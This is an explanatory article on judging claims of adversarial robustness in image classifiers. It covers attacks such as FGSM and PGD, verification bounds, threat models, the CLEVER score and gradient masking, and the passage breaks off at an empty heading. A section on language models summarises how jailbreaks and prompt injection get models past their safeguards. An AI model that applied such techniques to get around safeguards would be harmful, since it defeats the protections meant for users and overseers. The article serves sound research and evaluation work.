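# How to evaluate a claim of adversarial robustness: attacks, verification and the limits of indirect measures

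## Adversarial examples and what a robustness claim asserts

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. A defence is a way of building or training a classifier that is intended to make it robust. People who publish a defence usually report the share of test images on which the model stays correct whatever an attacker does within certain limits. This number is hard to check because those limits allow far more altered images than anyone could try.

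A classifier computes a score for every class (the field also says "logit") and answers with the class that scores highest. For an input x whose correct class is y, the margin is

m(x) = score of y at x − highest score of any other class at x.

Suppose a program that reads digits is given a picture of a 3 and scores "3" at 5.0, "8" at 3.5 and every other digit lower. Its answer is right, with a margin of 1.5. If a change to the picture lowers the score for "3" to 4.1 and raises the score for "8" to 4.4, the margin becomes −0.3 and the answer is wrong.

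An adversarial example is an input changed, within stated limits, so that the model gives a wrong answer. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the changed photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives both percentages and notes that people cannot tell the two pictures apart.

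Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output. The model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size w. If every pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × n × w. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 the score rises by about 1,050 times the average weight, although no single pixel looks any different. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same effect to occur.

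### Norm balls and local robustness

A claim about small changes needs a way to measure them. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The norm ball of radius ε around x contains every input x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of defences with radii that most of the field uses. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the radii are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. These two balls allow quite different changes, so a result for one does not carry over to the other. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Within the ℓ∞ ball, all of them can change at once by 8 brightness levels out of 255, which gives a Euclidean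 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. Within the ℓ2 ball, a single number can change by half the entire range, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

The radius also has to be small enough that the true class stays the same throughout the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can get 70% of those right, so the reported accuracy reflected a weak attack.

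Local robustness at x is then the statement

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε: m(x') > 0.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives the condition in nearly this form, adding that x' must be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The condition is difficult to establish because it must hold for all such x'. Even if one counts only images that an 8-bit file can hold, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values within the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. There are therefore up to about 10^3780 images around a single photograph, and a negative margin on any one of them makes the statement false.

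Definitions vary a little between papers. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) requires only that the model's prediction stay the same across the ball. A model that classifies an image of a truck as a frog at every point in the ball is robust at that image under this definition, but not under the one above.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the model is locally robust. Since each input x lies in its own norm ball, an unperturbed input that the model misclassifies counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

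*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines the other common measure as the average (or median) distance from a test input to its nearest adversarial example. This measure does not require the evaluator to choose a radius, but models with the same average can have different robust accuracies. Suppose one model's nearest adversarial examples all lie at a distance of 0.030, while half of another's lie at 0.010 and half at 0.050. Both average 0.030. At ε = 8/255, about 0.031, the first has a robust accuracy of zero and the second of 50%; at ε = 0.020 the figures are 100% and 50%. The average also depends on which inputs are included. The "adversarial severity" of Bastani and colleagues covers only the inputs that fail within ε, while *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and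 Tripakis, 2020) uses the same name for the average over all inputs.

### Two basic attacks

*Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) divides attack algorithms in the same way. Some search for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and others fix the radius and search for the worst input inside the ball. The two attacks that appear in almost every evaluation fix the radius. Both use the loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class little confidence, and its gradient ∇L, which lists how fast the loss would change as each pixel value rises.

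The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The method moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a two-class linear classifier, this is the most damaging change in the ℓ∞ ball. For a deep network it is a guess, because the gradient at x describes the loss only very near x, and the direction that raises the loss may change well before the step ends. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the best attack.

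Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any point outside the norm ball to the nearest point inside it. In the ℓ∞ case, this is clipping. If ε is 8 brightness levels, a pixel value that started at 100 can range from 92 to 108, so a step to 109 is clipped to 108. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the ball, and in their most intensive tests they restart from many such points, because a search that gets stuck from one start may succeed from another. A common variant of the attack minimizes the margin directly. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, prefer this variant because, they argue, scores respond more linearly than probabilities to changes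 in the input.

Adversarial training uses these attacks to make a model more robust. At each training step, the developers attack the current model and train it on the resulting images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the model's parameters to minimise the average, over the training data, of the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. The attack approximates the highest loss, and ordinary training minimises the average. In the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, which gave one-step adversarial examples half the weight in training, the error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large radii, networks trained this way overfitted to the one-step examples and had no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD examples instead. With a seven-step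 attack, each training step needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy. The larger CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues tested reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with standard ones, finds that the gap has narrowed in recent models but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes.

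### Why attacks give an upper bound and proofs a lower one

That adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also shows how much a robustness figure can depend on the attack used to measure it. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues measured the same network's accuracy as 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. An evaluator who stopped after the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Even 45.8% may be too high, since another attack could lower it further.

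A successful attack produces a specific x' inside the ball, and anyone can run the model on x' and see the wrong answer. This refutes local robustness at x, however the attacker found x'. A failed attack shows only that the search, which visited perhaps a few thousand points, found no adversarial example. The input may be robust, or the adversarial examples may lie where the search did not go. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss the attack causes. They found several published defences with high obscurity and almost no robustness.

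A proof of local robustness must cover every point in the ball. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof or for a counterexample. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Many sound verifiers return no answer on some robust inputs, and all of them can run out of time, so the lack of a proof does not show that an input is not robust.

Now take one set of test inputs, one norm and one radius, and let

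- A be the inputs that the model still gets right after all the attacks,
- R be the inputs at which it is locally robust,
- V be the inputs at which a sound verifier has proved local robustness.

Every input in V is in R, because the verifier is sound. Every input in R is in A, because a locally robust input has no adversarial example in its ball for an attack to find. So V is contained in R and R in A, and dividing by the number of test inputs gives

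accuracy under attack ≥ robust accuracy ≥ verified accuracy.

The argument fails if the attack goes outside the ball, if the verifier has a bug, or if the attacks and the proofs use different radii or images.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attacks break 300 of those, leaving 600, so accuracy under attack is 60%. A verifier proves local robustness at 480 of the 600, so verified accuracy is 48%. The other 120 are undecided because no attack succeeded and no proof was found. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 48% and 60%, and the width of that interval is the undecided share. Stronger attacks or better verification can narrow it. If a stronger attack broke 50 of the undecided images, the upper end would drop to 55%. If the verifier, given more time, proved another 40, the lower end would rise to 52%. Excluding the 100 images that the model got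 wrong before any attack would raise the original interval to 53% to 67% without any change in the model.

Occasionally a verifier settles every input, which makes it possible to check how good the bounds were. Tjeng and colleagues did this for four small MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different ℓ∞ radius. The table gives their error rates as accuracies, and the last column uses certificates from an earlier, less exact method.

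| Radius ε | No attack | Under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Verified earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, PGD missed 27 that had an adversarial example in the ball at radius 0.1, and 976 at radius 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that it was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball. In every row, PGD's estimate was closer to the true figure than the older certificates' bounds were. This fits the reasoning of Croce and colleagues, who rank defences by attacks alone because proofs often badly understate robustness. But showing that PGD had come close required the exact verifier, and these networks are tiny by current standards, with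 4,804 internal units each.

On another small MNIST network, trained by a different method, the same verifier did much worse. With a limit of twenty minutes per image, it could only show that robust accuracy at radius 0.1 was between 69.19% and 85.64%, leaving 1,645 images undecided. An older verifier had certified 372 of those as robust. Proofs from different sound verifiers can be combined, so including these reduces the undecided count to 1,273 and raises the lower bound to 72.91%.

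## State the claim so that it can be refuted

Nobody can test the statement "this classifier is robust to adversarial examples" as it stands. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence without a threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes) is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If the developers can dismiss every successful attack as outside the claim, no experiment can refute it. If every change is permitted, an attacker can replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, or alter the model's weights, and every defence fails.

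### What the threat model has to fix

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Every successful targeted attack also meets the untargeted goal, so a model withstands targeted attacks on at least as many inputs as untargeted ones. A paper that reports only the targeted figure may overstate robust accuracy. In some systems, only one kind of error matters. For example, someone who writes malware wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program.

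The permitted changes are defined by a norm, a radius and the range of valid inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. The choice of starting image also matters. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) surveys defence papers, and in nearly all of them the attacker receives a random test image. Against a model with 60% robust accuracy, such an attacker fails 60% of the time, but one who can try ten random images fails on all of them only 0.6% of the time.

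A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and the defence. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, sometimes a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse is not always true. For example, if attackers had to choose a method before the defender trained a detector of adversarial examples, the defender could train it on samples of their attacks, but attackers who can study the finished detector will change their method.

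### Secrets and fresh randomness

Kerckhoffs' principle allows some secrets. In cryptography, the key stays hidden even though everyone may know the algorithm. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

Suppose a developer adds one fixed random vector to the classifier's scores and keeps the vector secret. An attacker who knows the underlying model expects scores of 5.0 and 3.5 for some image and observes 5.7 and 3.1. Subtracting the expected scores from the observed ones reveals the secret vector, (0.7, −0.4). A defence that draws new random numbers for every input is less vulnerable, because learning one draw does not reveal the next. The developer must still publish the distribution of the draws, and an attacker who knows it can look for changes to the input that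 fool the model on most draws. The claim must also state how often the model must be right over repeated draws on the same input.

### Attacks outside the stated ball

If developers claim robustness to changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, an adversarial change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 does not by itself refute the claim, because on a CIFAR-10 image its ℓ2 norm can be as high as 5.5. Carlini and colleagues call such a finding important and useful, since it may show that the defence has limited value in practice, but they do not count it as a break.

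By 2018, the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues had survived many attempts to break it within the ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 it was designed for. Gilmer and colleagues left each digit and a narrow border around it unchanged and altered the background pixels freely. Accuracy fell to 0%, although anyone could still read the digits. They also drew a single line across the image at a random angle. This needed no knowledge of the model, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error. Neither experiment refutes the claim about radius 0.3, but both would refute a broader claim that the model reads digits robustly.

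### Radii at which the claim cannot be true

Every ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around an image contains the uniform grey image that Mądry and colleagues described. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so it can be both correct and robust only on images of one class. With ten equally common classes, as in CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at this radius cannot exceed 10%, so any higher claim can be refuted without running an attack.

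A similar argument applies to any two images with different labels. If they are a distance d apart, the point halfway between them lies in both balls once the radius reaches d/2, and no single answer there matches both labels. Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit is less than 9. Most balls of radius 9 therefore contain a real image of another digit. Even at radius 4.5, a model cannot be robust at both a typical digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

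Smaller radii can still be too large, depending on the images. People can often read MNIST digits through ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable. Carefully chosen changes do damage at smaller radii than noise does. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point to CIFAR-10 defences that aimed for robustness within a radius of 32/255 (about 0.125). Other researchers had used changes of that size to turn pictures of one class into another, and 25/255 had been enough to fool human labellers reliably.

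### Defences that may refuse to answer

Some defences decline to classify an input that looks suspicious. A model that refuses everything never gives a wrong answer, so the claim has to include a rule for when a refusal counts as a failure. A natural rule is that the model must answer correctly on the original image and may either answer correctly or refuse on altered versions. That rule does not suit every system, because an attacker who wants to lock out a legitimate user succeeds when the model refuses. Carlini and colleagues add that a system may be allowed to refuse adversarial images but still have to classify ordinary noisy ones.

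The developers also have to report how often the defence rejects untouched images. Suppose a strict threshold rejects 90% of adversarial images and 20% of untouched ones, and a lenient threshold rejects 60% and 3%. Quoting the 90% with the 3% would be misleading, because neither threshold achieves both. Carlini and colleagues recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots both rates for every threshold.

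### A vague claim made testable

Take the sentence "our training method makes image classifiers robust to adversarial attacks". A version that someone could refute might read:

> For at least 60% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the released model gives the labelled class under every change that has ℓ∞ norm at most 8/255 and keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker knows the code and the weights and wants any wrong answer. The model uses no randomness and never refuses to answer.

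To refute this, a critic needs valid adversarial examples for 4,001 of the test images, counting those the model gets wrong without any change. A rotated photograph does not count, nor does a change of 9/255. The new sentence is also much narrower than the old one, because it concerns a single trained model and does not support the idea that the training method would work on other data.

### Why use a norm ball at all

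Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls are a highly limited model of real threats. But they argue that a precise limit makes robustness computable in principle, and that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. The second argument is right when the realistic attacker can make every change in the ball, because that attacker can copy any attack that works there. It is less clear for an attacker with paint and stickers, who can alter a road sign drastically but cannot set each pixel in a car's camera.

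The ball also saves labelling work. If every image near a labelled photograph has the same true class, an evaluator can label millions of altered images without asking anyone what they show. According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended robustness within the ball as a toy problem in 2014, hoping its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues judged that this had not happened by 2018, and that the best defences did little more than optimise the measure itself.

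"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" mainly objects that real attackers are rarely limited to changes people can't notice. It reports finding no convincing example of a product or service whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film it off a television, because the viewers don't mind. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A norm also doesn't measure what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

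An attacker can even submit unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on these images, such as adversarial training, make this easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that developers should assume that a higher test error makes a system less secure.

Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on this point in a section of the same paper. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that developers should weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often they expect an attacker to be present. In one comparison, a defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another defence was never the best choice. Those figures come from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack on the defended model would raise the threshold. The dispute is over how useful a norm-ball result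 is to someone securing a product. A developer who makes no security claim can largely accept the criticism.

### Does every classifier fail the definition?

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, object to the definitions of robustness. They call a classifier globally robust if, for some fixed radius, its answer stays the same throughout the ball around every possible input. They prove that, for real-valued inputs, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can meet this condition. If two inputs get different answers, the answer must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and every ball around that point, however small, contains inputs with both answers.

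In the simplest example, a classifier takes one number as input and switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. It is locally robust at the training point 0.7 for radii below 0.0054, but at the switching point it is not robust for any positive radius. On an MNIST network, a verifier took less than two seconds to find two inputs within 0.001 of each other that the network classified differently.

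Izza and Marques-Silva infer that attempts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". In the version they presented in 2025, they write only that such attempts can be ineffective, but they still hold that any result showing a network to be robust in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers, is "necessarily incorrect".

The proof is sound, but this last conclusion does not follow from it. The one-number classifier is locally robust at 0.7 for a radius of 0.005, regardless of what happens at 0.6946, and a verifier that proves this is correct. Any classifier that separates classes must have boundaries, so it is wrong to require robustness within a fixed radius of every input.

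Izza and Marques-Silva consider limiting the claim to a finite list of inputs, but object that nobody would need a classifier if the inputs were known in advance. Their objection would be fair if the list were meant to be complete, but a test set is a sample, and people use it to estimate robust accuracy just as they use it to estimate ordinary accuracy. Izza and Marques-Silva are right that this estimate assumes future inputs will resemble the sample, and that proofs for the sampled inputs do not remove the assumption. Another option is to let the model refuse to answer near its decision boundaries, which again raises the question of what is lost when the model refuses.

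### Balls that contain another true class

Tramèr and colleagues tested what happens when the true class changes inside the ball, using an MNIST defence proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They wrote a program that changed 100 test digits, within that radius, to resemble the closest training image of a different digit, and one of the researchers edited another 50 by hand. Forty people then read the images, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

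The defended model gave the original label to 96% of the automatic images, roughly as expected from the proof. It agreed with the human readers on 63% of those images and on only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the model was robust even to changes that had turned one digit into another.

A smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters an image's true class. A model that is robust at a radius above ε* must make errors like these, while a radius below ε* leaves out larger changes that are harmless, such as shifting the image slightly. Avoiding both problems would require a distance measure under which every harmless change is smaller than every change that alters the class. Tramèr and colleagues show that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly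 by giving each input the label of its nearest labelled example.

The standard CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 also has this problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that reached a then-record 74% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They showed people images that had fooled the model and estimated that humans would score about 90% on the attacked test set, because roughly one image in ten no longer fitted its label. The human study was small, so the 90% is a rough figure. If it is about right, some of the model's errors are on images whose labels are no longer correct, and a score near 100% would be suspicious.

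The same flaw can make a model look worse than it is. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, inspected 695 counterexamples that a leading verifier had found for one MNIST network at radius 0.03. By their counts, the network's answer was in fact a reasonable reading of the altered image in 79 cases, or 11.4% (they print 12.86%). They propose accepting any label that about 30% of a panel of other classifiers give to the original image. This cut the share of doubtful counterexamples to 3.2%, but the number of images proved robust, out of about 1,000, rose only from 294 to 307. The rule can also excuse a real error, because if the panel accepts both 1 and 7 for the original, the model may answer 1 for an altered image that is plainly a 7.

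### Text has no natural ball

For large language models, it is hard to say what should replace the ball. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to these models. Their leading example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards to produce harmful text. An altered photograph must stay close to the original because the right answer depends on what the original shows, but a jailbreak has no original to stay close to, since a model should not give instructions for a bomb whatever the prompt. Attackers use role-play, very long inputs and strings of gibberish, and some retrain the model.

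The goal is vague too, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the output, and many such judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success. It is also unclear what should count as an attack, since a user can ask a model to repeat a harmful passage they supplied. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, often has a clearer goal, although the attacker can still write almost anything. For example, an evaluator can check whether the model sent an email it should not have sent.

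For scientific progress, Rando and colleagues recommend working on narrow, formal problems. One possibility they mention is to limit jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length. They argue that a field that cannot solve such problems has little hope of solving the rest. This is their response to the objection that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones, though they agree that showing a real vulnerability is worthwhile even when nobody can define the harm exactly.

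A refutable claim might be that no prefix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) makes a given model comply with any of 100 listed requests, with compliance judged by a published rule. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 such prefixes, and finding one that works would refute the claim. The claim covers only these prefixes, so a role-play spread over a long conversation would not refute it, even if it easily got the same answers.

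## Why gradient and Lipschitz scores do not show robustness

Direct evidence for a robustness claim, from strong attacks or a verifier, takes a lot of computation to produce. Papers on defences therefore often also report a proxy property, which is easier to measure than local robustness and tends to accompany it. Common proxies are small gradients, a smooth loss surface and a low estimate of how fast the model's scores can change.

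Among ordinary models, small gradients can be a sign of robustness. If a model's scores change slowly as the input changes, its gradients are small, and it also takes a larger change to the input to flip its answer. But a developer who designs or trains a defence to have small gradients may break that link, because only some ways of making gradients small move the decision boundary away from the images. Researchers have observed that robust models tend to have small gradients, but this doesn't establish what the developer needs to show, that models with small gradients are robust.

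Accuracy under a fixed attack can mislead in the same way, because a change to the model that merely makes the attack fail looks like progress. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that cleans up images before classifying them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the defence had 75% accuracy in the original style of evaluation and 0% against a stronger attack at the same radius.

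A proxy supports a claim only if someone has proved that it implies local robustness at the stated radius, and only if the model meets the proof's conditions. Such a proof exists for one proxy, the Lipschitz constant.

### A Lipschitz bound is a proof

Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance throughout the norm ball around x. Any number L for which this holds is a Lipschitz bound, and the smallest is the Lipschitz constant. For an input x' at distance d from x,

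m(x') ≥ m(x) − L · d,

and the right-hand side is positive whenever d < m(x)/L. No change smaller than m(x)/L can alter the answer. With a margin of 1.5 and L = 10, that radius is 0.15. If L = 10 holds only within 0.1 of x, the proof stops at 0.1.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove this separately for each rival class and take the smallest of the resulting radii. The Lipschitz constant is the largest size of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball. For an ℓ2 ball, this size is the gradient's Euclidean length. For an ℓ∞ ball, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because an attacker can change every pixel by the full radius at once.

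A network applies its layers in sequence, so if each layer stretches distances by at most some factor, the product of those factors is a valid L for the whole network. This product is usually far too large. If a network computes the margin through ten layers, each of which can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, and a margin of 1.5 proves robustness only within a distance of about 0.0015.

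*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that avoid this problem by design. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product is at most 1 too. For ℓ2 changes, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, which allows for one score falling while another rises. A margin of 1.5 gives a radius of 1.06, and computing it takes one run of the model. Developers still have to train the network to produce large margins.

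### CLEVER, an estimate of the constant

Most networks do not come with a useful Lipschitz bound, and finding their exact Lipschitz constant is hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that even a rough approximation is hard to guarantee. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, any fast algorithm will be wrong on some networks by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description.

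Weng and colleagues therefore proposed estimating the constant from samples. They named their score CLEVER, for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For an image x and one rival class, the procedure is:

1. Compute the margin at x between the model's answer and the rival class.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around x, compute the gradient of that margin at each, and keep the largest size found.
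3. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a highest possible value, to the 500 maxima, and take that highest value as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by the estimate. If the result exceeds R, report R.

For untargeted attacks, the evaluator does this for every rival class and reports the lowest score. Each class takes 512,000 gradient computations per image.

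The score uses a fitted curve because the largest gradient in a sample is usually smaller than the largest in the ball. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the maxima of large samples can settle into only three families of distribution, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. If the 500 maxima lie between 3.2 and 3.9, the fitted upper end might be 4.0, and a margin of 1.5 would then give a score of 1.5 / 4.0 = 0.375. Weng and colleagues tested the fit and failed to reject it for nearly all their images. But a curve can fit the sampled gradients well and still miss a narrow, steep region that no sample reached.

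Jordan and Dimakis wrote a program that computes the exact Lipschitz constant L for small networks and used it to measure the error in CLEVER's estimate. On networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, the estimate was 37% too low on average, which makes the radius about 1.6 times what the true constant supports. Taking the largest sampled gradient gave an estimate 42% too low, so CLEVER's curve fitting corrected little of the error. On networks trained on synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high. The multiplied layer bound was 213% too high on the digit networks. It gives a radius about a third of what the true constant supports, but that radius is valid.

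An underestimate of L does not always give a false radius. The margin rarely falls at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary, so m/L usually leaves some room for error. Still, Weng and colleagues' own tests produced false radii. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, they compared ℓ2 scores with the distances at which Carlini and Wagner's attack forced the class the model ranked least likely. On 25% of the images, the attack found an adversarial example closer than the score. For two other ImageNet models, it did so on 4%. They note that the Inception-v3 gaps were fairly small, which matters if the score is used as a rough guide, but if it is reported as a safe radius, one adversarial example inside that radius refutes it.

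A defended MNIST network in the same paper shows the general problem with proxies. The network's usual units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The defence replaced them with units whose output also has a ceiling. For the least likely class, the average ℓ2 score rose from 1.257 to 3.312, but the average distance at which Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. The average score was now higher than the average attack distance, so some images must have had an adversarial example within the radius that the score indicated was safe. The score probably rose because a unit at its ceiling has a gradient of zero. Weng and colleagues nevertheless took the higher scores as a sign that the defence had made this network more resilient.

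### Goodfellow's staircase

In the same year, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, described a way to make the score wrong deliberately. A staircase function is placed in front of any vulnerable model and rounds each input value up to the next of a fixed set of levels. With 255 levels, the rounding is about as fine as that of an ordinary image file, so the model works as before. Between steps, however, the output is constant, so the gradient is zero, and a random sample will almost never land exactly on a step.

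A model with a single input value x is enough to show the effect. Let its margin be

m(x) = 1.5 − 10t, with t = ceil(10x)/10,

where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. At x = 0.05, t is 0.1 and the margin is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 until x reaches 0.1. Just above 0.1, t jumps to 0.2, the margin becomes −0.5 and the answer is wrong. The distance to an error is therefore barely more than 0.05. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero, so its estimate of L is zero, m/L is infinite, and the score is R, however large the evaluator made R.

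Without the staircase, t is x. The margin at 0.05 is then 1.0 and its gradient has size 10 everywhere, so the score is 0.1. This equals the true distance to an error, because the margin reaches zero at x = 0.15. At this input, adding the staircase halved the distance to an error and raised the score from 0.1 to the maximum.

A staircase has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps, and CLEVER's theory covers only functions that have one. Goodfellow avoids this problem by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. If each ramp in the example is a billionth wide, the margin falls by 1 over that width, so the true constant is a billion and m/L gives a correct but useless radius of half a billionth. The ramps cover one part in a hundred million of the line, so there is a 99.5% probability that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss them.

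Goodfellow adds that a digital computer rounds every number, so every function it computes changes in tiny jumps and never quite meets the theory's condition. This is usually harmless, but rounding can also turn a very small gradient into zero, and someone who gets a good score can't tell whether this has happened.

### The reply from CLEVER's authors

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answered that the CLEVER score is a tool for network designers, who know how their model processes its input. A designer who knows about the staircase can keep it when computing the model's outputs and ignore it when computing gradients. This is one of several ways to recover masked gradients. Weng and colleagues tested it on a 121-layer ImageNet model, adding either coarse colour rounding or JPEG compression. The average CLEVER score for randomly chosen target classes was 0.356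 without either step, 0.262 with rounding and 0.278 with compression. Neither step raised the score, and Weng and colleagues concluded that Goodfellow's concerns "can be safely eliminated".

In the one-input example, their method restores the gradient of size 10, and the score at x = 0.05 becomes 0.5/10 = 0.05, the correct distance. At x = 0.09 the margin is also 0.5, so the score is again 0.05, but the answer flips just beyond a distance of 0.01. The score is wrong there because the substitute gradient describes the model without the staircase, which is still part of the model being attacked. The reply therefore makes CLEVER a better estimate, but the score is still not a lower bound on the distance at which the answer changes.

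The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the evaluator knows what is suppressing the gradients and can remove it. The remaining worry is masking that nobody has noticed. Weng and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to be rare. They use the raw scores, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and they sample widely enough to escape small masked regions, but an evaluator would get no warning from either precaution if the method failed.

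### Small gradients at the test image

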